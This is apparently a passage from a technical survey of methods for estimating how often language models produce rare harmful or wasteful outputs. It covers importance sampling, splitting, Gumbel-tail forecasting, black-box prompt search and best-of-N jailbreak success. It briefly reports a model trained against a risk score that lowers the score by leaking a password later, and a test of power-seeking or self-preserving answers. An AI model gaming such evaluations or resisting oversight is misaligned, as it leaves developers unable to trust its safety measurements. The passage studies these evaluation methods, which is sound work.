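Parulekar and Liu tested how the choice of distribution affected estimates for 12 tokens, using hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer network. With a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That number fell to six with ten degrees of freedom, one with five and none with three. On Python code and English words, the choice made little difference.

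Keeping five degrees of freedom but letting all coordinates take extreme values together also removed the last large underestimate. When heavy-tailed coordinates are independent, their extremes partly average out in directions that depend on many of them. Under the fitted distribution, the probability of a value six standard deviations out is about 0.0003 along a single coordinate, but only about 0.00000005 in a direction that depends equally on all 512. If the coordinates take extreme values together, it is about 0.0003 in every direction. With independent coordinates, the estimate can therefore depend on how the analyst whitens the activations, because rotating the coordinates leaves them uncorrelated but changes which directions have heavy tails.

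The random steps can also reach activations that no text would produce, and QLD's artificial combinations have the same problem. Repeating the calculation did not reveal these errors, because the runs agreed closely even where they were all wrong. Over five runs per token, differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance of the logarithmic error. Each estimate is also slow, taking 408 seconds per token on the two-layer network, compared with 1.3 for QLD, 72 for ITGIS and 132 for MHIS.

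### From single tokens to harmful answers

These tests differ greatly from how people use language models. The networks have at most four layers, the input tokens are independent, and the rare event is a single token, which a developer could filter out. A chatbot's answer can be hundreds of tokens long, and the model usually samples each one from its predicted probabilities. No single vector of activations determines such an answer, so neither QLD nor GA-AMLS applies to it directly.

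Most research on whole answers fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model's randomness leads to a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open chat model. It gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. They then used importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model whose activations they had altered to make it less likely to refuse. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match plain sampling, for probabilities down to about one in 10,000.

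Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, then reweighted its outputs. In their main test, the event was that a chosen token appeared anywhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. The model assigns this token a probability at every step, even when it doesn't choose it, so they could use these probabilities to calculate a precise reference value and check their estimates. On GPT-2, 128 samples taken after training typically gave an estimate within a factor of 15 of the true value in 95% of repetitions. For texts that had to contain three chosen tokens in any order, the method reduced computation by a factor of at most 11 compared with plain sampling, including the computation used for training.

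Splitting also works on whole answers and does not need a fitted distribution of activations. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at intervals, group the unfinished answers, and copy or drop some so that every group gets a similar share of the computation. They weight the answers to keep each group's total probability unchanged. Since every new token comes from the original model, the estimate is unbiased however they form the groups.

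Unbiased estimates can still vary widely. For a small story-writing model whose true probability of writing a toxic story was about one in 80,000, estimates from one of the best versions of the method had a standard deviation larger than that probability. This version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while grouping by toxicity score alone was less efficient than plain sampling. For three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, but these harmful answers were much more common than the toxic stories, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%.

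Nobody has yet checked probability estimates anywhere near one in a billion for harmful answers. Harmfulness depends on the whole text, so an analyst cannot get its probability directly from the model's next-token probabilities. Obtaining a reference value by plain sampling would again require around 100 billion answers, and a judge would have to label each one.

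## Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment from a small test

A developer might test a language model on a thousand queries before release, and users might then send it millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how risky the worst of those later queries will be. They measure how close each test query comes to producing a harmful answer and extrapolate from the ten that come closest.

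### Elicitation probabilities

A chatbot usually samples its answers at random, so the same query can get a thousand refusals and then a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability $p(x)$ as the probability that a sampled answer to $x$ shows the behaviour in question. Two queries that both got a refusal in testing can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in 10,000 and one in ten billion.

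Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds, so that $Q(100)$ is the level reached by the top 1%. The forecasts cover three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ deployment queries. The forecast for it is $Q(n)$.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
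- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once, which is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p(x_i))$.

The aggregate risk can be high even if each query is very unlikely to elicit the behaviour. If 100,000 independent queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

### The Gumbel-tail formula

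A straight line through the largest elicitation probabilities would sooner or later pass 1. Jones and colleagues therefore work with the elicitation score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and has no upper limit. They assume that the highest score among many queries follows a Gumbel distribution, one of the three possible limits for a maximum that came up with CLEVER. The chance that this maximum exceeds a high value $s$ is then

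$$1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(s-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(s-\mu)/\beta}.$$

The highest of $m$ independent scores exceeds a high $s$ about $m$ times as often as a single score does. Dividing by $m$ therefore gives the share $S(s)$ of single queries above $s$, and its logarithm is a straight line:

$$\ln S(s) = a s + b, \qquad a = -1/\beta.$$

Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving for $s$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $-(\ln n + b)/a$. (The paper prints $\ln n - b$, a sign error.) Converting the score back to a probability gives

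$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor, which is less than 1 because $a$ is negative. Suppose the top 1% of test queries reach an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. The factor is then $9.21/13.82$, or two thirds.

| Share of queries | $-\ln Q(n)$ | $Q(n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 13.82 | 0.0001% |
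| Top 0.1% (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.14 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.09 | 1.7% |
| Top 0.0001% (forecast) | 2.73 | 6.5% |

A developer who expects 100,000 queries would therefore forecast a worst-query risk of about 1.7%. From the same line, the developer would also forecast that about one query in 2.4 billion gets a harmful answer at least half the time.

The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the top 0.1% had reached three in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.27%. In a test of 1,000 queries, that level depends on a single query. Jones and colleagues reduce this noise by fitting the line to the ten highest scores with ordinary least squares.

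### Four assumptions

The calculation relies on four assumptions:

- Test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.
- The queries are independent draws from it.
- The scores have a Gumbel-type tail, so $\ln S$ is a straight line.
- The ten highest test scores already lie in the straight part.

Independence can fail because people copy each other. If a working jailbreak spreads online, thousands of users may send it within a day, and both the behaviour frequency and the aggregate risk will exceed the forecast. Copies can also distort the test. If the ten highest scores all belong to one group of near-identical queries, the slope of the line will mostly reflect small differences in wording.

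The third assumption is stronger than assuming that the maxima tend towards a Gumbel distribution. The maxima of normally distributed scores also do so, but the logarithm of a normal tail bends downwards instead of following a straight line. Extreme value theory makes the line a good approximation over a limited range beyond the data, which may be shorter than the developer needs. In the example, a normal curve through the same two measured points would give 0.7% for 100,000 queries instead of 1.7%.

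Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel form by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Taking the best of more and more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar linear relationship. The analogy makes the form plausible, but evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### The test against a log-normal model

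For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries. They mostly measured the probability that the tested model would output one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from its token probabilities without sampling answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the corresponding base models.

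The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the test scores, which makes $-\ln p$ log-normal. It therefore extrapolates from typical queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores. The errors in the table are average differences in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50 and 2.4 a factor of about 250.

| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
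| Worst-query risk, share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that share and the average log error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries lowered the average log error by 0.68 for the Gumbel-tail method, but by only 0.08 for the log-normal method.

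*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the method overestimates more often than it underestimates. The fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that about one query in 1,000 exceeds. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest score is rarer, at about one in 1,800. The fit therefore places the top scores over too narrow a range of rarity, so the forecast scores rise too fast as rarity increases.

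Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers per query and checking each for a keyword that indicates useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any deployment query would have an elicitation probability above one half. In another experiment, the queries were system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. The behaviour being forecast was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The worst-query forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

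In all these experiments, a computer drew the test and deployment queries independently from the same source, so the first two assumptions held by construction. The results therefore don't show how large the error is when those assumptions fail.

### A cluster that the test set misses

Even a test set drawn from the right distribution can lack the queries that matter most. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that gets a harmful answer 90% of the time, while all other queries follow the line in the example. About 90% of 1,000-query tests would contain no such query, so they would miss the trick just as RoMA can miss rare exceptions. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten of them, and almost certainly at least one. The developer would usually forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7%, but the true value would be 90%.

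The ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, so they would fit the line just as well if the trick didn't exist. A more flexible curve would have the same problem. By the $3/N$ rule, the developer would need about 30,000 test queries to have a 95% chance of including the trick at least once.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real users' chatbot prompts from the part of the WildChat collection marked as toxic. The behaviour was starting the reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was about 60 times too low, although the second set was only eight times as large. A cluster missing from the smaller set or a tail heavier than the fitted line could cause such errors.

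They propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error to about a third while barely changing the model. In an artificial task where a model had to keep a password secret, a stronger version of the training cut the squared error about 60-fold. The straight tail is then partly a result of training. They tested the method only on new prompts of the same kinds as those used in training. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

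### When deployment queries differ from test queries

Comparing a sample of deployment queries with the test set is not a reliable check of the first assumption. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of difference and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. If two in 100,000 deployment queries are of a dangerous kind that the test distribution lacks, a sample of 1,000 deployment queries will contain none of them 98% of the time, but the worst of 100,000 queries will probably be one of them.

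The developer can allow for a difference between test and deployment queries when its size has a known limit. If high-risk queries are at most ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the correct forecast for 100,000 queries is no higher than the test distribution's forecast for a million. In the example, this raises the figure from 1.7% to 6.5%. The limit of ten is an assumption about rare queries, and data on ordinary queries cannot confirm it.

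Users also react to the model. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries and that people may put a model to new uses as its abilities grow, but they did not study these shifts.

### How much data the tail's shape requires

Extreme value theory describes the shape of a tail with the tail index $\xi$. It is zero for the straight line of the Gumbel-tail method, positive for heavier tails, and negative for tails that end at a finite value. An estimate of $\xi$ from $k$ tail scores has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, which is roughly 0.3 for ten scores and a true value of zero.

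An error of that size greatly changes the forecast. If the level and slope at the top 0.1% in the example stay the same and only $\xi$ changes, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 0.26% when $\xi$ is −0.3, 1.7% when it is zero and 20% when it is 0.3. Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, so the Gumbel-tail method has to assume that $\xi$ is zero.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in $\xi$ between two models takes at least 1,570 tail scores from each. If the tail is the top 5%, that means 31,400 prompts per model. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise $\xi$ by 0.28, and every fitted curve passed the Anderson–Darling test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

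The larger samples give moderate support to the Gumbel form. Zhou scored the toxicity of answers from four open models and transformed the scores to remove their upper limit. The estimates of $\xi$ ranged from −0.18 to −0.004. The 95% interval included zero, the Gumbel value, for two models. It was entirely below zero for the other two, and a straight-line forecast would be too high for them. The scores were for single answers and on a different scale, so they are only indirect evidence about elicitation probabilities.

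### Updating the forecast during deployment

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts vary with the test set and that a small test may not reach the extreme tail. Their deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries. They suggest checking which extreme value distribution fits in each case and giving a measure of uncertainty with each forecast.

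They also propose continuing to forecast after release. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability among the queries received so far, refit the line, and estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. In the example, the highest probability among the first 10,000 queries should be around 0.2%. If one query had a probability of 5%, which only one in 590,000 should reach, the developer would have good reason to distrust the line.

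Updating uses real queries, so it is less vulnerable to a mismatch between test and deployment. But it gives no warning of a dangerous kind of query before the first one arrives. The developer also has to measure elicitation probabilities on live traffic, which can take many sampled answers per query.

### Measuring the tail without fitting a curve

Angell and colleagues make that measurement with fewer samples by using importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered copy of the model. For a harmful-answer probability of about one in 10,000, 500 samples are enough. Most of the earlier experiments counted only one specific sentence as harmful. Here a judge model decides whether each answer is harmful, so the estimate depends on the judge being right. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

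Small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about one in seven million to one in 700 with the most harmful paraphrase. The lower figure is far too low for them to check by plain sampling, but the pattern held across many requests. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk.

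To forecast the risk of new queries, Angell and colleagues drop the Gumbel form and use the measured distribution directly. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test queries has a harmful-answer probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

For instance, if one test query in 2,000 exceeds $\tau$, the chance that at least one of 5,000 new queries exceeds it is 92%. The formula assumes that test and deployment queries are independent draws from one distribution. If no test query exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau) = 1$ and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries.

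The forecasts matched the results well, but the forecasting task was easy. The researchers put a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases into the test set and the rest into the deployment set, which was only 2.3 times as large. With 25 paraphrases per request, nearly every request had some in both sets. The experiment shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings, but not how well it predicts the risk of new requests.

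### Black-box models and artificial prompts

Outsiders usually cannot see the weights of a commercial model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's replies. RareTrap uses the vocabulary of a small open model, called the surrogate, to turn 200 random Gaussian numbers into a 40-token prompt. It then applies multi-level splitting to these numbers, using the most extreme tenth of the replies to set each new level.

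They measured two kinds of wasteful behaviour instead of harmful content, namely replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. With the same surrogate, the estimated probability of an overlong reply ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For two commercial models at high reasoning settings, the estimates were 1.3% for GPT-5.4 (from 1,900 prompts) and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 3,700 prompts).

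RareTrap assumes no particular shape for the tail, and its prompt distribution is known exactly because a computer generates the prompts. But the prompts are strings of nearly random tokens, which no user would write. Replacing one surrogate with another lowered the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B from 54.5% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as reference values for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

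In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95% interval from sampling. The researchers do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events. The splitting formula treats the reply to each prompt as fixed. This held for the open models, which always output the most likely token. The two commercial models sampled their replies at random, so a prompt could pass a level by chance.

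### Beta distributions for repeated attempts

An attacker can also send the same request many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast what share of a fixed set of harmful requests will succeed at least once in $N$ attempts. They assume that each request has its own success probability $\theta$, that the attempts are independent given $\theta$, and that $\theta$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$, the share that succeeds is then approximately

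$$1 - C N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ describes how many requests have a success probability near zero. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% within 1,000 attempts and 90% within 10,000. With 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues note that the fitted values hold only for the chosen set of requests and may change with a different one.

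Under a Beta distribution, every request succeeds eventually. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single Beta distribution could not describe its data, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never succeeded in 100. Its model adds a group of requests whose success probability is exactly zero. If 30% of the requests in the example belonged to that group, the success rate could never pass 70%. A hundred failed attempts are not enough to tell whether a request belongs to the group, because they are also compatible with a success probability of up to 3%. The long-run forecast therefore again depends on the assumed distribution.

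The judge's errors also add up over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests many times gave a success rate of 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of being counted as a success within 1,000 attempts.
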